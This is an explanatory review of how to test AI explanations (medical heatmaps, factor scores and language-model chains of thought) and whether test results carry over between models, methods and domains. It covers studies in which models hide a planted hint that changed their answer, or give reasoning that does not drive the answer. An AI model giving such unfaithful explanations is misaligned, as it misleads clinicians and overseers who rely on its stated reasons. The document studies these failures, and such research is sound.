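# Testing AI explanations separately for each model and each domain: evidence, assurance and regulation

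## What an AI explanation is and why some want it tested

An AI explanation is anything a person receives as the reason for an AI system's output. It may be a coloured overlay on an X-ray, a ranking of the factors that most affected a risk score, or a few paragraphs of written reasoning. For example, a dermatologist may have to decide which of two forms of rosacea a patient has. The dermatologist leans towards one, but a decision-support system returns the other, along with a reason. The dermatologist can't tell from the answer alone whether it is right, so the decision whether to act on it depends heavily on the reason.

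How often the system gets diagnoses right doesn't show whether its reason deserves that weight. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) points out that most medical AI benchmarks score accuracy. Few studies of medical systems have looked at the explanations. Some researchers want makers to test explanations too, before deployment and separately for each model and each kind of use.

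### Heatmaps, factor scores and written reasons

Many explanations of image models and risk scores come from an attribution method, an algorithm that scores how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. It is a separate calculation run on a finished model. For an image, software displays the scores as a heatmap over the picture. Grad-CAM, a widely used attribution method, works on networks that pass an image through layers of filters, each of which produces a coarse map of where in the image it responded. Grad-CAM computes how sensitive the model's score for a label such as "pneumonia" is to each map, weights the maps accordingly, adds them together and enlarges the result to the size of the image. The user has to choose which layer to read from, and the heatmap sometimes highlights background or imaging artefacts, according to the guide *Explainable Artificial Intelligence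 (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026). Ablation CAM instead removes parts of the model and records how the prediction changes. The two methods produce heatmaps that look much the same but measure somewhat different things.

When the inputs are measurements, the same idea gives a list of weighted factors. In March 2025 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in Britain, held a workshop on explainability. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* gives the example of a model that takes in body mass index, cholesterol and blood pressure, which should come with an account of how it uses each input and how important each one is. SHAP, a popular technique for this, estimates what each factor adds to the prediction across many combinations of the other factors. Some workshop participants pointed out that SHAP itself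 rests on a model that needs explaining.

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, give their reasons in text. A self-explanation is a model's written account of its own answer, and a chain of thought is the step-by-step text it writes before answering. Neither involves a separate algorithm that inspects the model, which raises doubts about them. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that a language model has no access to the process that generates its answers, so its explanation is unlikely to be genuine introspection. That may be too strong. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's own explanations helped outsiders predict its behaviour better than explanations from other models did, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that self-explanations contain some information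 about the model that an outside observer would lack.

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, give an example of how the text can go wrong. They asked a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, an exam question about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. It produced a series of steps and the correct answer, acetazolamide. When they changed "acute" to "chronic" in the question, the new chain of thought still discussed acute mountain sickness and ended in the same answer. Keeping the answer may not have been a mistake, since two clinicians who reviewed a sample of such edits found that the original answer nearly always remained defensible. But the steps would have misled a reader who took them for a record of how the model handled the edited question.

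### Faithfulness, plausibility, consistency and usefulness

In *Evaluating Explainability*, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025) propose testing an explanation for four qualities. They work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the output (Lago and colleagues call it fidelity). Mayne and colleagues give the example of a language model that assesses two patients for heart disease. The patients' profiles differ only in age, but the model gives different answers, so a faithful explanation should mention age.

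Plausibility is how well an explanation agrees with what a human expert would say. A heatmap for pneumonia is plausible if it marks the areas of the lung where a radiologist would look for pneumonia.

An explanation can be faithful without being plausible. Lago and colleagues describe a classifier that is supposed to separate sick patients from healthy ones using a scan, but relies on patient information in the background of the image. A heatmap that highlights this text is faithful because the classifier used the text, but implausible because no radiologist diagnoses a tumour from the patient's details. The heatmap is useful because anyone who looks at it can see that the classifier is broken. If a different attribution method, run on the same classifier, highlighted a patch of tissue where a tumour might well be, most radiologists would find that heatmap more reassuring, even though it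 would misrepresent what the classifier used.

Both qualities are separate from the accuracy of the answer. Afolabi and colleagues describe two mismatches that matter in medicine: a correct answer based on spurious reasoning, which erodes clinicians' trust, and a wrong answer with a persuasive rationale, which endangers patients. A wrong answer can also come with a faithful explanation, if the explanation accurately describes the bad reasoning that led to the answer.

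Xu and colleagues call a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, decorative when it does not drive the final answer. It is unfaithful only if it also misdescribes what did drive the answer. Decorative text can still be useful, for instance by giving a doctor arguments to check, but it cannot serve as evidence of how the model reached its answer.

Consistency is how little an explanation changes when the input changes in ways that should not matter, such as when a patient moves during imaging or a machine uses a different radiation dose. If a slightly rotated mammogram gets a very different heatmap, a doctor has little reason to rely on either one. But consistency alone proves little, because a heatmap that always lit up the centre of the picture would be perfectly consistent.

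Usefulness is how much an explanation improves the reader's performance of a task, by making decisions more accurate or faster. Lago and colleagues say that only studies with medical professionals can establish usefulness. A faithful explanation may still be too technical for ward staff to use.

Researchers use these words differently. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) calls usefulness "utility" and applies "plausibility" to explanations that people find coherent and understandable. Herrewijnen and colleagues also include how convincing an explanation appears. The difference matters because, as they note, technical vocabulary can convince a layperson while a doctor spots the flawed reasoning. Such an explanation is implausible when measured against expert judgement, even if it persuades many patients.

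### What a test result applies to

Suppose a manufacturer tests the heatmaps of a chest X-ray classifier and finds them faithful. That result applies to the model version, attribution method and images used in the test, and does not show that the classifier's explanations are good in general. Lago and colleagues ask makers to report the audience, task and model along with any result. They reason that an explanation method that works for one task may not suit another. For example, a heatmap for a model that sorts images into "sick" and "healthy" has to show which regions mattered, while one for a model that outlines tumours has to explain decisions about single pixels.

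A domain is the kind of task people use a system for, together with the kind of data and the patients or customers involved. Reading chest X-rays of adults in an emergency department is one domain, and reading those of newborns in intensive care would be another. A medical device's intended purpose is its maker's official statement of what the device does, for whom and in what setting. It may not match the domain, because a hospital can use the device on patients the statement doesn't cover.

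A configuration is one combination of model version, explanation method, prompt or settings, domain and type of user. Replacing Grad-CAM with another attribution method creates a new configuration even though the model's diagnoses stay the same, because the doctor now sees different pictures. The prompt is included because even removing a comma can change a language model's output, as Herrewijnen and colleagues note.

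Carry-over is the degree to which a test result for one configuration predicts the result for another. A good result from one careful study could apply to a whole family of products if carry-over is high, but to little beyond the tested configuration if it is low.

There are early signs that it may be low. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) reports that the faithfulness of self-explanations depends heavily on both the model and the dataset, and the pathology guide warns that the faithfulness of Grad-CAM can vary across datasets and tasks. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, compared three image networks that classify chest X-rays. The first network's heatmaps looked the most stable under one attribution method, and a different network's did under another. Testers might still learn to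 predict this kind of variation, but anyone who wants to reuse an old result has to show that it still applies.

### The proposal and its rivals

The proposal is that a system's maker should show how good its explanations are, for that model and that domain, before the system is used where errors do serious harm. A new model or a new domain would need new evidence. The results could become part of an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

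Elangovan and Ting come closest to saying this in print. They want manufacturers that claim a medical device is explainable to name its attribution method when they apply to a regulator, and to validate the device again if they change the method. They also want checks after approval that the method in use is still the approved one. They compare claiming stable explanations without naming the method to claiming statistical significance without naming the test. Their evidence is narrower than their proposals, since it covers two closely related attribution methods and one X-ray task. It measures how far heatmaps shift when a network is trained further, not how faithful they are.

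Other groups have proposed parts of the same idea. Lago and colleagues say that developers must define and justify thresholds for their four qualities separately for each application, and they set no pass marks themselves. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025), a proposed framework for Britain's National Health Service, calls for research into how stable explanation methods are across datasets and model architectures. Participants in the MHRA workshop wanted developers to test explanation tools carefully with the people who will use them, though the MHRA has not adopted that as policy.

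The main reason for the proposal is that a false but convincing explanation can make a wrong output harder to catch. A doctor often can't verify a diagnosis quickly, so the doctor checks the reason given for it. This works only if the reasons for wrong outputs tend to look wrong, as the heatmap of background text does. If the reasons look good whether or not the output is right, the doctor will miss errors, and the check may be worse than none because it makes the doctor more certain. Herrewijnen and colleagues raise this concern specifically about self-explanations, citing studies in which people found them persuasive even when the model's answer was incorrect.

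*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar among doctors. In the study, 46 dermatology physicians first answered questions alone. They then saw a language model's answer and the sources it cited, which came from a collection of guidelines, textbooks and case reports. After judging whether those sources supported the model's answer, they could revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when physicians had started with the right answer and the model was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) if they saw no support in the cited sources, and in only 8 of 23 (34.8%) if they did.

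These numbers are small, and the physicians' own ratings determined the groups, so the harder questions may have ended up in the second one. Citations also offer evidence for an answer without describing how the model reached it, and the study did not measure faithfulness. It was sensible for the physicians to rely on apparent support, since the system was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters saw support, against 65.8% of the rest. Over the whole study, the assistance led physicians to correct 110 wrong answers and change 23 right ones to wrong ones. If anything, this makes the problem harder, because doctors who rely on a usually sound signal are badly placed to notice when it fails.

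Some who share the worry propose alternatives to testing explanations model by model. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) propose that experts certify how well a system performs. This is a form of outcome validation, which tests whether a system gives correct results or improves health but does not test its explanations. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) favours models simple enough to read, such as a cardiovascular risk model with 12 inputs. A regulator could approve such a model once its maker had supplied a valid explanation of the whole model. Another option is to accept evidence gathered once for a whole class of models. Mayne and colleagues provide some support for this option. They found that self-explanations helped to predict behaviour in all 18 language models they tested, although between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading.

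## How explanation quality is measured for one model and one task

Whether a test result carries over to another model or task depends partly on what the test measured. For heatmaps, Lago and colleagues at the FDA set out a procedure that tests consistency, plausibility, faithfulness and usefulness, in that order. The written explanations of language models need other tests, and researchers disagree about whether those tests measure faithfulness.

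### Four steps for heatmaps

Testing in this order mainly saves effort. A maker can run the first three steps on images it already has, but testing usefulness requires medical professionals to do the task with and without the explanation. Lago and colleagues therefore want makers to test usefulness only for explanations that pass the first three steps. Consistency comes first because a doctor can't rely on an explanation that changes erratically, even if it is good in other ways.

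To test consistency, the tester alters an image in a way that should not matter, for instance by adding noise or turning it slightly, and compares the heatmaps from before and after. One measure is the average squared difference between matching pixels. Another is intersection over union (IoU), which compares two regions A and B:

IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Intersection over union (IoU) is the area that both regions cover divided by the area that at least one of them covers. If each region covers 100 pixels and they share 50, the IoU is 50/150, or 0.33. Identical regions score 1, and regions that don't overlap score 0. A heatmap has no sharp edge, so the tester must first decide which part of it counts as the region, and that choice affects the score.

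Plausibility uses the same formula, except that B is an area marked by an expert, such as the outline of a tumour. If the explanation is a list of factors, the tester can correlate its ranking with an expert's. Lago and colleagues suggest also taking account of the surrounding tissue that radiologists look at for context, which eye-tracking can record. Otherwise a heatmap would score lower for highlighting tissue that radiologists themselves use.

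Faithfulness is harder to test because no expert can outline what the network used. In a deletion test, the tester removes or alters the inputs listed as important in the explanation and watches the output. Suppose a model puts a patient's risk of heart disease at 80%, and its explanation ranks blood pressure first, cholesterol second and age third. The tester replaces one value at a time with the average for all patients. If the risk falls to 50% without blood pressure, 70% without cholesterol and 78% without age, the ranking was right, whereas a larger fall for cholesterol than for blood pressure would show that it was wrong. In a longer version, the tester removes the inputs one after another, in order of importance or in reverse, and tracks the output.

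With images, the tester blanks out the patch that the explanation highlights and checks whether the model's output changes. The altered image is unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change because the image is strange, not because the patch mattered.

The weight-randomisation check tests whether a heatmap depends on what the network learned. The tester replaces the network's weights, the numbers it learned in training, with random numbers and compares the heatmaps of the same image before and after. If they look alike, the original heatmap can't have depended on that learning. A method that only traced the outline of the breast would fail the check. Passing doesn't show that the method is accurate, since a heatmap can depend on the weights and still misdescribe what they do.

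A tester can also run the explanation method on a model that people can read directly, such as a decision tree, and compare the explanation with the tree's actual rules. This shows definitively whether the explanation is correct for the tree, but the result may not carry over to a deep network.

*The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* compared several of these measures on models that classify tabular data and found that they disagreed, which left users unsure which explanation to choose. A maker that reports a faithfulness score therefore has to name both the measure and the explanation method.

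Testing plausibility before faithfulness can hide a model's faults. The heatmap that revealed a classifier's reliance on patient information in the background would fail the plausibility test, and a tester who followed the order strictly would discard it. It would be safer to run the faithfulness test on an implausible heatmap at once, because the model may be at fault.

Lago and colleagues want makers to report the results on a scorecard. One half gives the scores, and the other describes the explanation method and software, the audience, the task, the model, the cases in which the method is known to fail, and how the maker validated it.

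### A trial on synthetic mammograms

Lago and colleagues tried the first three steps on 150 computer-generated mammograms, half of which contained one lesion. Software had placed the lesions, so their exact positions were known. The detector was a Faster R-CNN, a network that finds and locates objects in an image. It had learned from images of fatty breasts with lesions 7 mm in radius and was perfect at that task, so the researchers used 5 mm lesions for the trial to make it produce some mistakes.

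One study compared Ablation CAM, which removes parts of the model and records the effect, with Eigen CAM, which extracts the dominant pattern from the network's internal maps. Changing the X-ray dose or rotating the image made the heatmaps fluctuate noticeably, even though the detector's accuracy stayed stable. One of the study's published examples uses a rotation of 50 degrees, far more than a patient's movement would cause, so the dose results are probably the better guide to clinical use.

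Ablation CAM's explanations were significantly more plausible than Eigen CAM's. Their brightest area matched the lesion more closely, while Eigen CAM tended to give a broader picture of the image and could miss a small lesion.

To test faithfulness, the researchers covered the brightest area of each heatmap and ran the detector again. In a separate test, they randomised layers of the network. Covering the area marked by Ablation CAM changed the heatmap and made the detector less accurate. Covering the area marked by Eigen CAM left accuracy largely intact, which suggests that the detector did not rely on it. Randomising the layers reduced accuracy under both methods, as expected, so a tester who looked only at accuracy in that test would have judged both methods faithful. Lago and colleagues conclude that testers have to consider the changes in the heatmap and in accuracy together.

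The trial doesn't show whether Ablation CAM is good enough for a clinic. It covered one detector and 75 simulated lesions, with no clinicians. More fundamentally, the framework has no passing score, and Lago and colleagues expect consistency to matter most in some applications and faithfulness in others. So the procedure can rank two methods for a given model and task, but someone else has to decide what score would make a heatmap safe to show to a radiologist.

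### Four tests for language models

Suppose someone asks a language model whether a patient with a swollen, painful calf the day after a long flight is more likely to have a blood clot or a muscle strain. The model answers "blood clot" and explains that sitting still for hours slows blood flow in the legs. Researchers have four main ways to test that explanation.

One way to test an explanation is to plant a hint. The tester asks the model the same question again but adds that a senior consultant suspects a muscle strain. If the model switches its answer to "muscle strain" and explains only that cramped seats strain the calves, the tester marks the explanation unfaithful because it omits the hint that changed the answer.

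Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, ran this test on three small open models using general-knowledge questions. In one version, they told the model that a Stanford professor favoured a different answer. They counted only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer, and used a second language model to judge whether the reasoning mentioned the hint. The reasoning did not mention it in at least 80% of those cases.

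Measured explanation quality also depends on the judge. In one study, the judge agreed with the researchers' own reading 80% of the time. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) applied three detectors of admitted hints: a search for fixed word patterns, that kind of search combined with a language model, and a language model alone. Young concludes that the single percentages in published work do not describe an objective property of a model.

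Another test is to edit the model's chain of thought while leaving the question unchanged. For example, the tester can make the reasoning say that long flights speed up the blood and make clots less likely. If the model still answers "blood clot", the reasoning apparently made little difference. The tester can also cut the reasoning short or replace it with dots, and again expects the answer to change. A paraphrase with the same meaning should leave the answer unchanged.

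This test shows whether the reasoning is decorative, in Xu and colleagues' sense. It works poorly on easy questions, because a model that can tell from the question alone that a clot is likely will ignore the planted mistake, as most users would want.

A tester can also edit the question, for example by inserting "athletic" before "patient". If the answer changes to "muscle strain" but the new explanation never mentions that the patient is athletic, the explanation fails the test. Even this result is uncertain, because the added word may have led the model to focus on another part of the question, which then decided the answer.

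In one variant, a tester builds a new question from the reasons in the explanation and checks that the answer stays the same. *Position* (2026), a paper on training language models for self-consistency, describes the reverse, in which the tester alters a factor described as decisive in the explanation and checks whether the answer changes. *Walk the Talk?* tests whole concepts instead of single words, and compares those that the explanation implies were influential with those that actually were.

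The remaining test measures whether explanations help readers predict the model's answers. A reader sees the question and the model's answer, then predicts what the model would say about the same patient without the flight. Someone who has read the explanation should expect "muscle strain". The tester repeats this over many questions, with and without the explanations. If readers are right 60% of the time without them and 75% with them, the explanations improve accuracy by 15 percentage points. An explanation that misdescribes the model can make the predictions worse.

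Mayne and colleagues base their definition of faithfulness on this test. They call an explanation faithful if it makes the model's answers to similar questions easier to predict. This is close to what a doctor wants to know about a system, but it differs from usefulness, because a doctor who can predict the model's answer may be no better at diagnosing the patient.

### The self-consistency objection

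In all four tests, the tester changes some text and compares the model's outputs. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that such tests can only measure self-consistency, or whether a model's outputs fit together, while faithfulness concerns the process inside the model. One part of the network might produce the answer and another part, trained to match the first, might produce the explanation. Such a model could pass every test without describing how it reached an answer. Parcalabescu and Frank therefore call self-consistency necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

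They also compared the existing tests on 11 open models and five tasks, with 100 questions per task, and got very different results from different tests. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, 1% of Llama 2 7B's explanations passed the hint test, while 65% passed the test that edits the question. GPT-2, a much weaker model, scored 100% on the hint test and 0% when the researchers cut its reasoning short. It got both scores because it hardly ever changed its answer, which counted as a pass when a hint was added and as a failure when reasoning was removed. Zaman and Srivastava's rule of counting only switched answers removes this problem from the hint test.

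The models are old and small by current standards, but the comparison does show that the tests can't all be measuring the same thing. Some of them may still be relevant to faithfulness. The same explanation could do well on a test of whether it admits to a hint and badly on a test of whether the model needed the explanation.

Parcalabescu and Frank propose their own measure, CC-SHAP, which needs no edits. It uses SHAP to score how much each word of the question contributed to the answer, does the same for the explanation, and takes the cosine similarity of the two sets of scores. The result is 1 if the proportions are identical. If three words contributed 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the answer but 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 to the explanation, the result is about 0.46, a sign that the explanation relied mainly on different words. CC-SHAP's results varied much less across repeated runs than those of the other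 tests. However, it takes around four minutes per example and requires output probabilities that sellers of closed models often withhold. Parcalabescu and Frank say that CC-SHAP, like the other tests, measures self-consistency, although it comes closer to the model's workings.

One reply to the objection is that predicting behaviour is enough. If explanations reliably help people predict what a system will do with the next patient, it may not matter to a hospital which part of the network produced them. The prediction test would still measure something useful, even if "faithfulness" is the wrong name for it. This reply is good as long as new patients resemble those in the test, but it is weaker for unusual patients, for whom a description of the actual process would be most valuable.

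The other reply is to intervene inside the model. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, in *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, erase the information in a reasoning step from the model's weights and see whether the answer changes. In the example, if the model stopped answering "blood clot" after being made to forget that sitting still slows the blood in the legs, it had been relying on that fact. The test is lenient because a whole chain of thought passes if a single step affects the answer. It applies only when the model gives the same answer with and without writing out its reasoning.

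*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another to see which ones affect the output. This method requires access to the model's internals, so an outside tester depends on the maker's cooperation.

Some evidence favours tests based on a model's weights over tests based only on its outputs. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) trained three models to score better on particular faithfulness tests. Training towards a weight-based test improved scores on both kinds of test, whereas training towards an output-based test did not always improve scores on the other output-based tests. But this does not fully answer Parcalabescu and Frank, who point out that nobody has settled how much the processes that produce an answer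 and its explanation may differ before the explanation counts as unfaithful.

Zaman and Srivastava argue that failures on the hint test can also mislead, because the test does not distinguish an incomplete explanation from an unfaithful one. In some models, more than half of the explanations that failed it passed other tests. They also found that a hint could influence the answer partly through the reasoning, even when the reasoning never mentioned the hint. For example, the consultant's opinion might lead the model to write about cramped seats, and that text might then push it towards "muscle strain". The stated reason would be a real cause of the answer, but the reader would not learn that the consultant's opinion had prompted it.

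Their other argument is less convincing. They sampled many responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one would mention the hint. For one model and the professor's hint, this chance reached nearly 90% with 16 responses. They take this as a sign that the explanations were merely incomplete, but a model that mentions the hint in only one response out of ten would do so at least once in 16 independent tries about 81% of the time, and a doctor normally sees one response. When the hint was in metadata or a visual marker, extra responses barely raised the chance of a mention.

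A failed hint test shows that the explanation left out something that influenced the answer, though the reasons it gave may also have played a part. In medicine, the omission alone could be serious, for instance if the model relied on a clinician's mistaken note.

### Checking the tests against known reasons

The dispute would be easier to settle if researchers could try the tests on explanations they already knew to be faithful or unfaithful. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) notes that without such cases, every existing measure is only a proxy.

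Human labels are one substitute. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) compared tests against such labels and reports that detection fails when models answer wrongly, which is when a doctor would most need it. Shen et al. (2026), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, evaluated eleven detection methods and found that detection was harder in fields that demand a lot of knowledge and with more advanced models. Both findings are discouraging for medicine. But human labelers can't see inside the model either, so their labels may partly reflect how plausible an explanation sounds.

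In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) gave a model known reasons for its answers. They made one copy treat Berlin as the capital of France and another treat London as the capital. Both copies should say no when asked whether Paris is the capital, but for different reasons. An explanation that mentions Berlin is faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second. A good test of faithfulness should give the faithful explanation the higher score, which random guessing would do half the time.

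In the February 2025 version, no test beat chance on all four tasks and both models. The test that replaces the reasoning with dots identified the faithful explanation in 82% of fact-checking pairs for one model and 28% for the other. Tests with a yes-or-no verdict did worst, partly because giving both explanations the same verdict counted as a miss. With yes-or-no scoring, the dots test succeeded in under 1% of pairs on the first model, compared with 82% when the researchers scored the change in the model's confidence. The scoring method can evidently matter as much as the idea behind a test. The supposedly known reasons for the models' answers were not always certain, though. On a task about analogies, the explanations meant to be faithful were often less natural for the edited model than the unfaithful ones, which suggests that the edits had not fully worked.

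Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026), in *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, avoided edits by designing tasks in which the output reveals the intermediate steps the model must have carried out. This let them label 3,066 chains of thought from 10 models on 13 tasks. Most tests did little better than guessing, and they got worse as the chains grew longer. The best test for whole chains scored 0.70, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, meaning it would rate a faithful chain above an unfaithful one about 70% of the time. The best result for single steps was 0.59, from a different test.

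Those two tests were also expensive to run, and neither performed as well in other settings. Tests, like explanations, therefore can't be assumed to carry over from one setting to another. Before using either test on a medical model, a maker would need evidence that it can tell faithful from unfaithful explanations for that model and that kind of question.

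## Whether heatmap results carry over to other image models and methods

A maker with a good heatmap result might later change the network, the attribution method or both. Elangovan and Ting varied both in one experiment on chest X-rays. Their experiment is the most direct evidence so far on whether a heatmap result still holds after such a change.

### The chest X-ray experiment

Elangovan and Ting took three image networks, DenseNet201, ResNet50V2 and InceptionV3, that had already learned to recognise everyday photographs, and trained them to sort chest X-rays into five classes: normal, pneumonia, tuberculosis, COVID-19 and lung opacity. They adjusted only the last layer, which turns the network's internal maps into a diagnosis, for the first ten rounds of training. They then adjusted every layer for another ten rounds, a step called fine-tuning. Afterwards all three networks had an AUC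 above 0.99, so they were about equally good at the task. AUC is the chance that a network gives a random image with a disease a higher score for that disease than a random image without it.

Elangovan and Ting then compared each network's heatmaps from round 8, before fine-tuning, with those from round 19. They kept only the 2,430 of the 3,354 test images that all three networks had classified correctly in both rounds, so that corrected mistakes could not explain changes in the heatmaps. Their main measure was the overlap (IoU) between the areas highlighted before and after.

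They did this with two attribution methods, both based on Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM++ weights each of the network's internal maps with a more complex formula than Grad-CAM's. LayerCAM weights every position within a map separately. The table shows the overlap scores. The overall figures are averages that give rarer classes more weight.

| | LayerCAM: InceptionV3 | LayerCAM: DenseNet201 | LayerCAM: ResNet50V2 | Grad-CAM++: InceptionV3 | Grad-CAM++: DenseNet201 | Grad-CAM++: ResNet50V2 |
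|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.777 | 0.699 | 0.519 | 0.643 | 0.690 | 0.383 |
| Normal | 0.806 | 0.833 | 0.531 | 0.622 | 0.816 | 0.379 |
| Pneumonia | 0.774 | 0.711 | 0.515 | 0.606 | 0.677 | 0.457 |
| Tuberculosis | 0.775 | 0.617 | 0.492 | 0.688 | 0.615 | 0.376 |
| COVID-19 | 0.720 | 0.825 | 0.609 | 0.404 | 0.818 | 0.379 |
| Lung opacity | 0.767 | 0.695 | 0.575 | 0.725 | 0.691 | 0.351 |

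InceptionV3 had the most stable heatmaps under LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 had the most stable under Grad-CAM++, so a maker that tested with only one method would pick a different network depending on which it used. The biggest drop was for COVID-19, where InceptionV3's score fell from 0.720 under LayerCAM to 0.404 under Grad-CAM++, while DenseNet201's hardly changed. On one COVID-19 X-ray that Elangovan and Ting reproduce, InceptionV3 scored 0.949 under LayerCAM and 0.071 under Grad-CAM++.

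### How much the reversal proves

The reversal involves only InceptionV3 and DenseNet201, since ResNet50V2 comes last in every row under both methods. They swap places in only one of the five classes, pneumonia. Their overall swap depends on how the classes are weighted. Tuberculosis makes up 4.2% of the test images but 53% of the overall score, and InceptionV3 has its largest lead under LayerCAM in that class. When Elangovan and Ting compared the networks image by image, InceptionV3's lead under LayerCAM was only 0.019, which they class as negligible, while DenseNet201's lead under Grad-CAM++ was 0.127. The two networks are therefore better described as nearly tied under LayerCAM and clearly apart under Grad-CAM++.

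The choice of measure matters at least as much. Elangovan and Ting also calculated how well the scores across the whole early heatmap correlated with those in the later one. ResNet50V2, the worst network for overlap, had the highest correlation under both methods (0.403 and 0.506). InceptionV3 had the best overlap under LayerCAM but the lowest correlation, at 0.220. This may be because the overlap measure counted any pixel above 20% of the maximum as highlighted. Two diffuse heatmaps would exceed that threshold over much of the image, so they could overlap heavily even if their brightest spots were in different places.

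There is a more basic problem with treating a high score as good. If a network learns to analyse lungs in a new way, a faithful heatmap ought to change. Lago and colleagues' test of consistency alters the input, but here the input stayed the same and the network changed. Before fine-tuning, most of each network was still what it had learned from photographs, and InceptionV3 was not yet good at the task. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, rose from 0.767 at round 8 to 0.965 at round 19. The experiment can't distinguish heatmaps that changed because the network's reasoning changed from heatmaps that changed for no good reason.

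A claim that names only the network is still too broad. Switching between two closely related methods, with the same network and images, lowered the figure from 0.720 to 0.404, which is a large drop. Methods built on different principles might well differ more. Elangovan and Ting's case for naming the attribution method in applications to regulators is therefore reasonable, but their data don't show which of the two methods, if either, describes InceptionV3 correctly.

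### Same image, different network

Earlier studies had found that heatmaps depend on the network. *Robust and Interpretable COVID-19 Diagnosis on Chest X-ray Images using Adversarial Training* (2023) ran Grad-CAM on one COVID-19 X-ray with six networks, including the three that Elangovan and Ting later used. All six classified the image correctly, but their heatmaps differed visibly, and some highlighted medical devices, written annotations or areas outside the lungs. Training mattered as well as design, since this stray highlighting was more common in networks with standard training than in those trained on deliberately altered images. The comparison used a single X-ray, so it is only an illustration.

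Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, measured the effect on a larger scale. They tested eight attribution methods on two tasks, detecting pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and detecting pneumonia. For each task, they trained two copies of InceptionV3 from different random starting points and one DenseNet121. They then scored the similarity of heatmaps for the same image from 0 (no resemblance) to 1 (identical).

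On the pneumothorax task, the two copies of InceptionV3 scored just 0.176 with SmoothGrad, a method that averages the network's sensitivity over many slightly noisy versions of the image. The most repeatable method was XRAI, which scores whole regions instead of single pixels, with 0.643 between the two copies and 0.487 between InceptionV3 and DenseNet121. Its scores were higher on the pneumonia task, at 0.836 and 0.754. Retraining the same design on the same data can evidently change the heatmaps a lot, so comparing two designs requires several trained copies of each.

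XRAI also shows why stability is a poor measure of faithfulness. It located disease better than the other seven methods and was the most repeatable, yet Arun and colleagues found that it failed the weight-randomisation check on both tasks. Some of its stability probably comes from the X-ray itself, which doesn't change with the network. Five of the eight methods failed the randomisation check on the pneumothorax task, but only two failed it on the pneumonia task. Passing on one chest X-ray task therefore did not guarantee passing on another, even with the same network design.

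### Heatmaps against radiologists

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, tested plausibility by comparing seven attribution methods with radiologists at marking ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others drew outlines that served as the human benchmark. All seven methods did significantly worse than the human benchmark. Grad-CAM on a DenseNet121 was generally the best combination, but its overlap with the reference was on average 24% lower than the radiologists'.

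Results varied widely around that average, even with the same network and the same heatmap method. For lung lesions, the overlap was 76% lower than the radiologists', while for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, the heatmaps did better than the radiologists. The gap was largest for findings that were small or had complicated shapes. Saporta and colleagues could not tell whether the method or the network was responsible for a misplaced heatmap.

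Results on newer medical networks are more favourable but easier to misread. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, Grad-CAM heatmaps had an average overlap of 0.72 with lesion outlines drawn by radiologists, across 912 CT images. Lung lesions were the worst case for Grad-CAM in the X-ray benchmark, so a maker who had used either result to predict the other would have been badly wrong. The comparison isn't like for like, because a CT slice shows a lesion without ribs in front of it and the two studies used different networks, but a reused result would have to hold across differences like these.

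*PulmoX-Net* describes a recent network for chest X-rays and reports that clinicians reviewed 100 of its Grad-CAM heatmaps. They judged that 95% at least partly matched the expected location of the abnormality, and that 9% had highlighting caused by visible artefacts. All 100 came from images that the network had classified correctly, so the review can't show what the heatmaps look like when the network is wrong. It also used only one attribution method, so it would not have detected the kind of difference that Elangovan and Ting found.

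Attribution methods sometimes agree. In *Development and validation of a deep learning model*, a study of tuberculosis screening among immigrants and refugees bound for the United States, Grad-CAM and XRAI generally marked similar regions. The published comparison covers ten X-rays, too few to estimate how often a doctor would see the two methods conflict. Data scientists seem to encounter such conflicts regularly. Elangovan and Ting cite a survey in which 84% of practitioners had come across conflicting explanations of the same prediction.

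### The best evidence that results do carry over

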